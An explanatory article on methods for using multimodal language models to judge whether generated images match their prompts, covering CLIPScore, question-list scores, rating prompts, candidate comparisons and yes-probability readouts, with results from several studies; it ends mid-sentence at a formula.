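# Judging generated images, video and audio with multimodal language models: written verdicts and yes/no probabilities

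## What does it mean for a language model to judge generated media?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Related models produce video, speech, music or sound effects. An output can be badly made, with smeared hands or a crackling voice track. It can also be well made but have the wrong content, such as four eggs when the prompt asked for five. Research on automatic judging deals mostly with wrong content. Papers call the absence of such errors "alignment". Because that word has another meaning in AI safety, *prompt match* is a clearer name for how faithfully an output shows what its prompt asked for.

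People can check prompt match by looking, and researchers test every automatic method against human ratings. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that these ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce. Comparing ten generators on 1,600 prompts means rating 16,000 outputs, and each new version needs new ratings. Researchers therefore hand much of the work to a multimodal language model, which accepts images, and sometimes video or audio, along with text. A model used this way is called a *judge*. The particular model a judging method runs on is its *backbone*.

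A recent example is *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark of visual metaphors whose default judge is the openly available model Qwen3.5-27B. Its validation study compared the judge with human annotators on 200 images. On multiple-choice questions, the judge reached more than 80% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the answer classes), and its ratings on a 1-to-5 scale differed from the human ones by less than 0.8 points on average. The 0.8 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most human ratings lie between 2 and 4, a judge that always answered 3 would miss those by at most one point. Researchers therefore prefer to measure how well a judge's scores rise and fall with the human ratings, which is called the judge's *human agreement*.

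### CLIPScore and the horse that eats grass

Before language models took over the job, the usual automatic measure was CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built it to grade captions written for existing images, and others later borrowed it for generated ones. It rests on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP has two separate encoders. One turns the image into a vector *v* (512 numbers in the version Hessel and colleagues used), the other turns the text into a vector *c* of the same length, and training pushes the vectors of matching pairs towards the same direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, rescaled:

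CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only widens the range of scores, because the cosines mostly fell between 0 and about 0.4. On a set of 17,000 expert judgments of captions, CLIPScore agreed with the experts better than older measures that compare a caption with several human-written ones.

Word order matters more in prompts for image generators. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed models an image with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating ...". CLIP chose the right caption 61% of the time when a verb linked the two nouns and 56% when a spatial relation did, while guessing would get 50%. A model behaves like a "bag of words" when its score depends on which words occur and hardly on how they fit together. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this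 to CLIP's training task, finding the right caption among many unrelated ones, which rarely requires word order. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval tests, most models lost little accuracy.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained simple linear classifiers to recover which colour belonged to which object from a single vector. On synthetic scenes with two coloured shapes, this succeeded 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the text vector. Comparing the two vectors, however, picked the correct caption over one with swapped colours only 56% of the time. Both vectors therefore contain the information, but their cosine similarity doesn't reflect it. A linear adjustment of the text vectors partly corrects this, but plain CLIPScore has no such adjustment and does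 badly on today's test sets. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, report that its rank correlation with human ratings is 0.17 on one large set of generated images and 0.06 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

### From an image and a question to one token

A multimodal language model processes the image and the text in the same network and compares them there, rather than comparing two finished vectors. In the models that Lin and colleagues used, a vision encoder (the image half of CLIP) turns patches of the image into a sequence of vectors, and a small adapter converts these into the format that the language model uses for text. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The converted patches, called image tokens, join the question's tokens in a single sequence. As the network processes this sequence, what it computes for "eating" can depend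 on the part of the picture where the horse's mouth is. In LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model from 2023, the image tokens come before the question and can influence how it is processed, but the question can't influence the image tokens. In CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained, the image and question tokens can influence each other.

At the end of the sequence the network outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of many thousands of entries. These numbers are the *logits*. They can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

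*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose that after the question "Does this figure show a horse eating grass?" the logits are 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "The". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 67%, 24% and 9%.

*Decoding* turns this distribution into text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, here "Yes". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and would produce "No" about one time in four. The software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again for the next one, repeating until the answer is complete. A user who sees only the finished answer cannot tell whether "Yes" had a probability of 67% or 99%.

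The remaining choice is the *readout*, the rule that turns the judge's output into a number. For a *written verdict*, we let the judge generate an answer, such as "Yes" or "4 out of 5", and parse the text into a score. For a *yes-probability*, we instead stop before decoding and take the probability of "Yes", which is 0.67 in the example.

### A trap in the name "VQA"

Visual question answering (VQA) is a standard computer vision task that consists of answering questions in ordinary language about an image. A VQA model is any model trained to do this. Judging whether an image matches its prompt can easily be framed as such a question, such as "Does this figure show …?", and many judging methods include VQA in their name or description.

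A "VQA-based" score can come from either a probability or a decoded answer. VQAScore, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses a VQA model's probability of "yes" as the score, without decoding an answer. The older TIFA also runs on a VQA model, but it splits the prompt into several questions, has the model generate an answer to each, and counts how many match the expected ones. Descriptions of a judge's "VQA-style verdicts" normally mean decoded answers. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), for example, the judge writes "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" for each item on a checklist. Two papers can therefore report a "VQA-based" score from the same backbone but use different readouts, in which case the results of one are not evidence about the other's method.

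### What the human raters provide

Most image studies use ratings from 1 to 5. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), whose wording is typical, raters answer the question "How well does the image (or video) match the description?" on a scale from 1 ("Does not match at all") to 5 ("Matches exactly"), where 3 means several minor discrepancies and 4 means a few. Three annotators rated each output. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.72 for images and 0.70 for videos. The raters therefore disagree fairly often, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings.

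Some data sets label only whether each image matches its prompt. Others record preferences, where a person picks the better of two images made for the same prompt. Preferences are quick to collect, but they mix how well an image matches the prompt with how good it looks, and their quality varies. Lin and colleagues went through 500 test items from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of preferences from web users, considered about half of the labels wrong, and kept 100 items. A judge's low score against such data may be due more to bad labels than to the judge's own mistakes.

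### Measures of human agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely judge scores and human ratings follow a straight line. It is sensitive to outliers, and it is lower when a judge's scores have the right order but bunch near 0 and 1. Ramos and colleagues reduce the effect of bunching by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores first. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall correlation, in its basic form, is the share of all output pairs that the judge orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly.

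The usual measure for match-or-not labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen matching image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. None of the order-based measures test *calibration*, that is, whether people accept about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8.

With five possible ratings, many outputs tie, and it is not obvious how to score a judge on a pair that the raters consider equal. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studies this problem in machine translation and gives a small example. Six outputs, which form 15 pairs, have the human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and another 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The first metric gets 14 pairs right, including the six ties, and swaps the last two outputs. The second orders nine pairs correctly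 but gives different scores to the outputs in all six tied pairs. The two metrics get almost the same value, 0.78 and 0.77, on the common tie-adjusted version of Kendall's tau. On three other versions, which leave out human ties, the second metric gets a perfect 1.0 despite its six errors.

Their remedy is a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

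It yields 0.93 and 0.60 for the two metrics. This formula has its own bias against scores with many decimals, because such scores almost never tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add *tie calibration* (unrelated to the calibration of probabilities), which counts two scores as tied when they differ by less than some threshold and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Because it picks the threshold using the same human ratings that the metrics are tested on, it may somewhat overstate the accuracy of fine-grained scores.

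A study's choice of measure can by itself bias the comparison between written verdicts and yes-probabilities, because written ratings tie far more often. In the translation data of Deutsch and colleagues, GPT-4 with a rating prompt gave equal scores to between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the language, while two metrics with decimal scores tied on at most 1.3% of pairs.

The problem with pooling is easier to overlook. Ramos and colleagues, like many others, compute one correlation over all image-prompt pairs. A judge can achieve some of this correlation by giving low scores to images for hard prompts, on which most generators fail, even if it can't tell which of two images for the same prompt is better.

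### The recurring image benchmarks

GenAI-Bench has 1,600 prompts from professional designers. About half need only objects, attributes, scenes and relations, while the rest also involve skills such as counting, comparison and negation. Lin and colleagues introduced the benchmark in the same paper as VQAScore, so the method's good results on it should be checked on other data. The image part now has 9,600 rated images from six generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E 3, which newer systems have long surpassed.

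TIFA160 is smaller and easier. It has 160 prompts, mostly from existing caption and prompt collections, with five images per prompt and ratings from 1 to 5. RichHF-18K provides a human misalignment score for each image, and Ramos and colleagues use the 955 images in its test set.

Winoground and NegBench use photographs with known right answers, not generated images. They test whether a judge can read a caption precisely, but don't directly measure its agreement with ratings of generated images. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A judge scores all four pairings of photograph and caption. It earns the text point if each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other, the image point if each caption scores higher with its own photograph than with the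 other, and the group point if it earns both. Random scores earn the group point one time in six, because both correct pairings must outrank both wrong ones. Human raters earned it on 85.5% of examples, and CLIPScore on 7.8%, which is below chance, according to Lin and colleagues. A tie doesn't count as a higher score, so a judge that answers "Yes" to all four pairings earns no points.

NegBench tests whether models understand words such as "no" and "without". In the version that Ramos and colleagues use, each of 5,914 photographs comes with four captions, only one of them correct, so guessing gets 25%. The caption with the highest score counts as the judge's choice. Some captions state what is present, some what is absent, and some both. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) and found that most CLIP models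 scored at or barely above the guessing level. On one of the benchmark's photo collections, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption named something present, and 3% when it named something absent.

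## How do judges that answer in words reach a score, and what do they miss?

Judges that give written verdicts answer a list of small questions about an image, rate the image on a scale, or choose the best of several candidates. Our example throughout is a prompt from Winoground, "three white and two brown eggs". Suppose a generator draws two white eggs and three brown ones instead. How heavily the judge penalises this mistake depends a good deal on how we ask it.

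### Lists of questions: TIFA and DSG

TIFA, which Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a language model that sees only the prompt. It writes questions together with the answers that a correct image should produce. For the eggs, these might be "What food is this?" (eggs), "How many white eggs are there?" (three) and "How many brown eggs are there?" (two). A VQA model answers each question from the image, and a program checks the answers against the expected ones:

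TIFA score = answers that match / questions asked

If the judge counts correctly, our image gets one answer out of three right and scores 0.33.

Cho, Hu and colleagues followed with the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), which produces the questions more systematically. A language model breaks the prompt into *tuples*, minimal statements such as "there are eggs" or "some eggs are white", and turns each one into a yes/no question whose expected answer is always "yes". The graph records which questions depend on which others. If the judge answers that there are no white eggs, the question of whether there are three white eggs counts as failed, whatever the judge answers. Our prompt could yield five questions: Are there eggs? Are some of them white? Are some of them brown? Are there three white ones? Are there two brown ones? A careful judge answers "yes" to the first three and "no" to the last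 two, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

Both methods are older than today's backbones, but lists of questions are still common. *TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 5,000 prompts with 12,074 yes/no questions. Its score is again the share of answers that match the expected ones, but the expected answer can be "no". The checklists of Arena-T2I Hard follow the same idea. DSG itself mostly serves as a baseline. In October 2026, Ramos and colleagues ran its published procedure on eleven recent backbones, changing only the model, so that the method's weaknesses can be told apart from those of its first judges.

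### Ratings with a reason: VIEScore

VIEScore, also from 2023, doesn't split the prompt up. It gives the whole prompt and the image to a strong general model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision, and asks for a rating from 0 to 10 with a written rationale. One request concerns how well the image follows the prompt, and another how natural and free of artifacts it looks. The judge replies in JSON, a simple format of named fields, so that a program can pick out the numbers. If a request returns several ratings, the lowest counts. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two results:

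overall = √(prompt rating × quality rating)

A judge might give our eggs a 6 for following the prompt, commenting that the colours are swapped, and a 9 for quality, which makes 7.3 overall.

Direct ratings are now a standard part of image benchmarks. A typical prompt, which Wei and colleagues reproduce in order to criticise it, asks for a score from 0 to 100 and an explanation of at most 20 words. Blending Concepts also uses direct ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5. With a direct rating, the judge chooses how many points to deduct for two wrong counts and may deduct a different amount next time, whereas a question list uses a fixed formula.

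### Choosing among candidates

We can also ask the judge to compare several images made from the same prompt instead of scoring them. *Listwise* judging shows all the images in one message, while *pairwise* judging shows two at a time. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) number the images and ask the judge to reply with only the number of the one that best matches the prompt and has the highest overall quality.

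In a listwise comparison, the judge picks the winner directly. Answers from pairwise comparisons have to be combined, most simply by counting how many other images each image beats. Eight images form 28 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 56 messages, while a listwise comparison takes one. Developers use these choices to pick the best of several samples and to reward a generator during training.

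The result is only relative. If one candidate has swapped colours and the other has six eggs, one still wins, so winning doesn't show that an image is acceptable.

### Ties at the top, and too many yeses

A list of five yes/no questions can produce only six scores. In practice most of these are rarely used, because a decent image passes most of its questions. When Ramos and colleagues ran DSG on Qwen3.5-27B and on the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, between 31% and 41% of the images in three test sets scored exactly 1.0. Squaring these shares shows that roughly 10% to 17% of image pairs tie at 1.0.

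Some of these ties are correct, since many images show everything their prompts asked for. But DSG can't rank these images against each other, and they become more common as generators improve. Someone choosing the best of eight good samples may find that several score 1.0.

Other ties come from judges that answer "yes" too often. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions DSG generated for Winoground whose correct answer was "no". At that rate, if its two mistakes were independent, it would miss both wrong counts in our egg example 64% of the time and give the image a perfect score. DSG earned the Winoground group point on 15.5% of examples with LLaVA-1.5 as the judge and on 9.8% with CLIP-FlanT5. Both figures are below the one in six that random scores would earn, because ties earn no point.

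Newer judges do much better. DSG reaches 44.5% on the same test with Qwen3.5-27B. Wei and colleagues hand-labelled 560 questions about generated images, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no", so a judge that always said "yes" would score 50%. GPT-4o answered 90.2% correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B 84.1%. These figures count both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, so they aren't a direct update of the 80%. At 90% per question, a judge gets all three questions on a list right about 73% of the time, again if the errors are independent.

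### Questions that don't test the prompt

Even a perfect judge would fail if the questions were poor. Lin and colleagues give the example of the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", for which DSG generated the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". The first question doesn't make clear which person it means. If the caller were angry and the person sitting nearby were happy, the answer to both questions would arguably still be "yes", because splitting the prompt into small statements lost the connection between what each person is doing and their mood.

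This weakness also appears with a language model newer than those of 2023. Ramos and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write questions both by first extracting tuples, as in DSG, and directly from the full prompt. For each Winoground example, they measured the overlap between the two captions' question sets (the number of questions in both sets divided by the total number of distinct questions). The overlap averaged 0.44 with tuples and 0.27 without. For 13% of the caption pairs, the tuple procedure produced identical sets, so no judge could have used the answers to tell the captions apart.

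Under the same scoring rule, switching from direct questions to tuple-based ones lowered the Winoground group score from 65.8% to 44.8% and the rank correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench from 0.67 to 0.57. A strong model therefore doesn't make up for the accuracy lost in the tuple step. Negated prompts cause a separate problem, because the scoring always treats "yes" as correct when the right answer is often "no".

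### Wrong counts, bent joints and smeared details

Counting is hard for judges even when the question is clear. Ramos and colleagues split the GenAI-Bench results by the skills each prompt requires. With Qwen3.5-27B, DSG's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.56 on prompts with attributes such as colours, 0.47 on prompts with counts and 0.43 on prompts with comparisons. The correlation for the yes-probability of a single question about the whole prompt also fell, from 0.70 on attributes to 0.60 on counts. Since both methods lose about 0.1, decoding the answers probably isn't what makes counts difficult.

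A direct rating can be wrong even when the judge counts correctly. Wei and colleagues show an image made for the prompt "eight bottles". The judge wrote that it showed ten bottles instead of eight, but scored it 85 out of 100. Two other flawed images got 90 each, even though the judge pointed out that one of them was missing strawberries. Accepting every image that scored above 80 would have let all three through. Wei and colleagues suspect that seeing the full prompt leads a judge to imagine details that aren't there. That may well happen, but it doesn't explain the bottle score, because the judge noticed the extra bottles and took off only 15 points. Wei and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often such errors occur.

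A list of questions built from the prompt can't catch flaws unrelated to the prompt. For example, nothing in "three white and two brown eggs" leads to a question about whether two eggs have melted into each other. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson tested whether judges notice such flaws when asked about them. They had more than 40 AI researchers and several language models compare pairs of images made from the same prompts, both overall and on six attributes.

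The raters' overall preference was tied much more closely to aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy and freedom from artifacts than to whether the requested objects were present. But the judges agreed with people most on the presence of objects. GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings was 0.50 for objects, 0.40 for anatomy, 0.35 for artifacts and 0.34 for style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rating also followed the presence of objects closely, whereas people's followed style and artifacts more.

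The judges' lower correlations on style and artifacts may be partly due to the raters, who agreed less with one another on both. Objects may have mattered little only because both images in a pair usually contained them.

In a cleaner test, Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered simple human figures from a 3D body model, half with normal joint positions and half with impossible ones. A human evaluator sorted 78% of them correctly, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 52%, about chance. The models tended to reject valid but energetic poses, such as running or kicking a ball. When the researchers asked for the joint angles before the verdict, the angles were reasonable, but accuracy stayed at 46% to 54%. On a test of whether one object was above, below or beside another, the human evaluator scored 99% and GPT-4o 75%. All of these judges date from 2024, so their scores shouldn't be applied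 to current models. But it is probably still true that a judge can agree fairly well with people overall (0.46 for GPT-4o) and miss a particular kind of flaw.

### An extra image can change the winner

Choosing among candidates seems to avoid some of these problems, because the judge doesn't need a consistent scale. But a judge that prefers image A to image B may choose B over A when we add an image D that it ranks below both, even though adding D shouldn't change that preference. Chang and colleagues call this *candidate-set sensitivity*.

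They took 300 prompts for which people had ranked nine images each, and kept the top three, A, B and C. They then added a fourth image, asked the judge to pick the winner, and repeated this with different fourth images up to fifty times per prompt. Each added image had to score at least a point below both A and B when the same judge rated it alone, and lose to both in two-image comparisons, regardless of the order in which the images were shown. They measured the share of prompts for which the winner was not always the same.

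Trivial differences between images can also change a close decision. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with up to fifty near-identical copies of a single worse image, which differed only in tiny shifts, brightness and compression. The difference between the two shares is the part that this noise doesn't explain. The last column of the table gives the same difference when the judge sees only two images at a time, in both orders.

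| Judge | Winner varies, different worse images | Winner varies, copies of one image | Difference in points | Difference with pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 | 0.3 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 | 0.4 |

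The added image almost never won (in 0.1% of trials with Qwen3-VL-32B), but it shifted the choice among the other three. The researchers read the winner from the probabilities of the image numbers, but the effect also appeared when they let Qwen3-VL-32B write its answer freely. In that test, adding the most disruptive of the worse images changed the winner for 32% of prompts, and adding the most disruptive copy changed it for 11%.

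The paper's title makes the result sound more specific than it is. Adding one worse image to the original three changed the winner for 19% to 27% of prompts, depending on the judge. Adding one of the near-identical copies changed it equally often, and adding a plain grey square did so nearly as often, at 15% to 22%. So the extra image doesn't have to be a worse one. Any extra image can change a close decision, and fifty different images offer more chances of that than fifty copies of one. Decisions between candidates further apart in quality were affected less. When the main candidates were the images that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth, the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22 points to 9.

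The order of the images matters too. Shuffling eight images changed Qwen3-VL-8B's top choice in 62.5% of groups. It chose the last of eight images 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, but in pairs it chose the first image more often. Averaging over several orders, the usual remedy, made the choice less dependent on position but left a difference between worse images and copies of 26 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and 25 points on Qwen3-VL-32B.

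Scoring each image alone avoids the effect because the judge never sees the other images. The measured difference was a negligible 0.3 points on both Qwen judges. But separate ratings distinguish similar images poorly. Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best of eight samples and measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick it achieved. Measured with HPSv2.1, a model trained to predict human preferences, separate ratings achieved 43% of the possible improvement, a single list 48%, and pairs in both orders up to 64%. Measured with human ratings on another set of images, separate ratings achieved 31%, a list 28%, and pairs 38%.

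The researchers calculated each of these separate ratings by averaging the numbers from 1 to 10, weighted by the judge's probability for each, rather than parsing a rating from its text. A parsed whole number would presumably distinguish close images even less well.

The evidence is less clear for closed models. Chang and colleagues took the images that had most disturbed Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on Claude Opus 5.5, with three attempts for each of 120 prompts. The winner changed at least once for 16% of prompts, compared with 18% when they repeated the same question. The images therefore had no detectable effect on Claude, but the test would have missed a small one because the answers changed so often on their own.

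### Did the judge miss the flaw, or did the score lose it?

A better rule for turning the judge's probabilities into a score would fix only some of these failures, the *readout errors*, where the probabilities distinguish the good image from the bad one but the rule discards the difference. It would not fix *perception errors*, where the probabilities are wrong because the network missed the flaw or detected something that isn't there.

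Suppose we ask whether there are three white eggs, and the probability of "yes" is 97% for a correct image and 55% for the one with swapped colours. The lower probability is some evidence of the mistake, but greedy decoding produces "Yes" both times, so the score doesn't reflect it. If the probability were 97% for both images, no readout could distinguish them.

Ramos and colleagues measured readout errors by keeping the judge (Qwen3.5-27B), the images and the questions the same and changing only the readout. Using the probability of "yes" for each question instead of the decoded answer raised the Winoground group score from 48.5% to 64.8%. The rank correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench rose much less, from 0.51 to 0.55. Decoded answers often tie, which lowers Winoground scores especially, so the smaller gain on GenAI-Bench is the better guide to ordinary use. People score 85.5% on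 Winoground, and the remaining gap must come from perception, the questions, or the way the answers are combined.

The experiments with image pairs contain a similar comparison. When Qwen3-VL-8B sees the same two images in both orders, it can contradict itself. On close pairs it chose the first image both times in 45% of cases. A method that counts votes has to call this a tie. Chang and colleagues instead took the difference between the logits of the two image numbers, which shows how strongly the judge leaned, and added up the results for both orders. If it leaned strongly towards A when A came first and only weakly towards B when B came first, A wins. In the test with eight samples, counting votes achieved 56% of the possible improvement. Deciding each pair by the summed logits and then counting wins achieved 63%, from the same 56 messages. (An additional rule for choosing the final winner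 brought the total to the 64% above.)

Perception errors look different in that the judge's probabilities can show uncertainty but still favor the wrong answer. One NegBench photograph has the correct caption "A bottle is not shown", but when Ramos and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B whether there was a bottle, it gave "yes" a probability of about 0.7. Asking about entire captions didn't help, because the false caption "This image features a bottle" scored 0.41 and the correct one 0.15.

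Some failures don't fit either description. The judge that counted ten bottles had identified the flaw but still gave 85 points, and the models that misjudged the pose had reported reasonable joint angles. In both cases the relevant information was in the written output, but the verdict reflected little or none of it. Reading a probability might not help in such cases, since the probability of the verdict could be just as poorly connected to that information.

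### What written verdicts do well

The bottle example also shows why people keep using written verdicts. Because the judge gave a reason, a reader can count the bottles and see that 85 is too generous, which a bare score of 0.85 wouldn't reveal. The stated reason may not be what produced the score, as the example shows, but a reader can still check it against the image. A question list is similarly useful because it shows which detail failed. If a generator keeps failing questions about counts, its developer knows what to work on.

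Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge in several ways, using answers from GPT-4o. One version fed the model's internal state to a small classifier and answered 91.4% of the 560 test questions correctly. Another wrote out its reasons before answering and got 91.1%, a difference of two questions. They kept the second version because its explanations show where an image departs from the prompt.

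Written verdicts also work with any model that returns text. Some of the strongest models don't expose their token probabilities, and Claude Opus 5.5, as Chang and colleagues queried it, returned only its answer. A better model can make up for a cruder way of getting a score. In the tests of Lin and colleagues, VIEScore with GPT-4's vision model earned the Winoground group point on 34.5% of examples, more than twice as many as DSG with LLaVA-1.5. If a closed model samples its answers, asking the same question several times and counting the replies recovers some of the gradation that a single answer lacks. Six "yes" answers in ten tries suggest a lower probability of "yes" than ten in ten, but this method takes ten calls.

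## How is a score read from the probability of "yes"?

Repeated sampling only estimates a probability that the network has already computed on its first pass. VQAScore, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses that probability directly, in three steps:

1. Insert the prompt into a fixed question, such as: Does this figure show "three white and two brown eggs"? Please answer yes or no.
2. Give the judge the image and the question, and run the network once.
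3. Take the probability of "Yes" as the answer.

In symbols:

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question containing the text)

The method is fast because it doesn't generate questions or parse an answer. On Qwen3.5-27B, Ramos and colleagues measured 0.099 seconds per image-prompt pair, compared with 0.379 seconds for DSG.

The published pseudocode differs slightly from the formula. It gives the model the question together with the answer "Yes" and looks up the probabilities of two tokens, "Yes" and the token that ends the answer. It then averages their log-probabilities, the default in the PyTorch function it calls. If the end token is almost certain, the resulting score is roughly the square root of P("Yes"), so 0.64 becomes 0.80. The images stay in the same order, but the score no longer equals the probability of "Yes".

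### Yes against no, or yes against everything

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65. If we compare only these two answers, the score is

7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82

This is called *renormalising* over yes and no. The result depends only on the difference between the two logits, here 1.5. *SAGE* (2026), a test of whether images show the intended sense of a word, notes that raw logits are enough for this calculation because the sum over the whole vocabulary cancels.

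VQAScore as defined above keeps that sum, so any probability given to other tokens, such as "The" or "It", lowers the score. The table adds a second image to show that this choice can change which image scores higher.

| | exp("yes") | exp("no") | exp(all others), summed | Full vocabulary | Yes and no only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 7.39 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Image B | 7.39 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

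Which order is better depends on what the other tokens are. If most of the remaining probability for image B is on "The", the judge's answer may have continued "The figure shows exactly that", in which case the low score of 0.51 is due only to phrasing. If most of it is on "Partly", the low score reflects real doubt, which renormalising would discard. Ramos and colleagues deliberately don't renormalise, so that off-target answers count against the image.

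When a judge follows the instruction, almost all the probability is on the two answers, so the choice of normalisation hardly matters. But not every judge follows it. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models rated videos from 1 to 5. With its thinking set to the minimum, Gemini 3 Flash Preview often gave a substantial share of the probability to tokens that weren't ratings, while two Qwen models put nearly all of it on valid ratings. The total probability of the permitted answers is therefore worth logging before choosing a normalisation.

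Some systems report the *log-odds*, log P(yes) − log P(no), which is 1.5 in our first example. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) does this with "True" and "False" to detect false statements about images. Log-odds rank images in the same order as the renormalised probability, but they spread out the values near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9.

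### Which "yes"?

A vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same answer, such as "yes" and "Yes", each with and without a leading space. A program that looks up the wrong one still returns a number, so the mistake is easy to miss.

Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested how the choice of tokens affects the score, using LLaVA-1.5 and POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. Over 9,000 questions, the model's most probable first token was always "Yes" or "No" with a leading space. They then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in lower case without the space. On the hardest 3,000 questions, which ask about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones shown, this readout counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.2 to 76.1, although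 the model's answers had not changed.

Token numbers also differ between models. When Jayakumar and Thilak reused LLaVA-1.5's numbers on Qwen2-VL and on a LLaVA version built on Mistral, F1 dropped to zero. When they looked up the answers in each model's own tokenizer, F1 was between 80 and 92 on all five models they tested. They couldn't establish whether the error affects any published result, because none of the six papers they surveyed states its readout.

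The probabilities of the different spellings of each answer then have to be combined. Suppose they are 0.30 for "Yes", 0.25 for "yes", 0.40 for "No" and 0.05 for "no". Jayakumar and Thilak take the largest value on each side because they want to reproduce the output of greedy decoding, which here gives "no". For a score, summing makes more sense because the spellings mean the same thing, and here the totals favour "yes" by 0.55 to 0.45. Ramos and colleagues sum the variants, as does *SAGE*. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal images, also includes forms with a leading space or line break, but only if they are a single token.

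### The wording of the question and the answers

Lin and colleagues tried 16 versions of the question on three backbones. The wording mattered most for LLaVA-1.5, whose Winoground group score ranged from 18.2% to 35.0%, compared with 40.8% to 46.5% for CLIP-FlanT5 and 25.8% to 30.2% for InstructBLIP. Differences of a point or two mean little because Winoground has only 400 examples. LLaVA-1.5 scored highest when the question asked for "a single word or phrase". Leaving out "Please answer yes or no" lowered its score from 29.8% to 25.8%, perhaps because more of the probability went to other ways of starting an answer.

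The answer words can matter even more. The table gives CLIP-FlanT5's Winoground group scores for questions that ask for different pairs of answers. One column uses the probability of the positive answer, and the other ranks images by how *improbable* the negative answer is.

| Answers requested | Positive answer | Negative answer, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 46.0% | 46.3% |
| true / false | 29.8% | 42.5% |
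| correct / wrong | 18.0% | 36.0% |

If the two answers always shared all the probability, both columns would be identical, because one probability would be 1 minus the other. The large gap for "correct" and "wrong" therefore means that much of the probability went to other answers. Renormalising might recover some of the loss, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this. LLaVA-1.5 scored slightly higher with "true" (31.0%) than with "yes" (29.8%), but the difference is too small to matter.

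For a question about how well made an image is, "good" and "poor" can replace "yes" and "no" in the same formula. The model is more likely to favour other words, such as "fair" or "excellent", so renormalising matters more. If a model tends to prefer "good" for any image, all scores rise together, which doesn't affect the ranking much but makes a fixed threshold such as 0.5 meaningless.

### Averaging over a rating scale

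The same idea works with more than two answers. Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced G-Eval in 2023 for judging written text. Instead of decoding a rating from 1 to 5, it computes the *expected rating*, in which each rating counts in proportion to its probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

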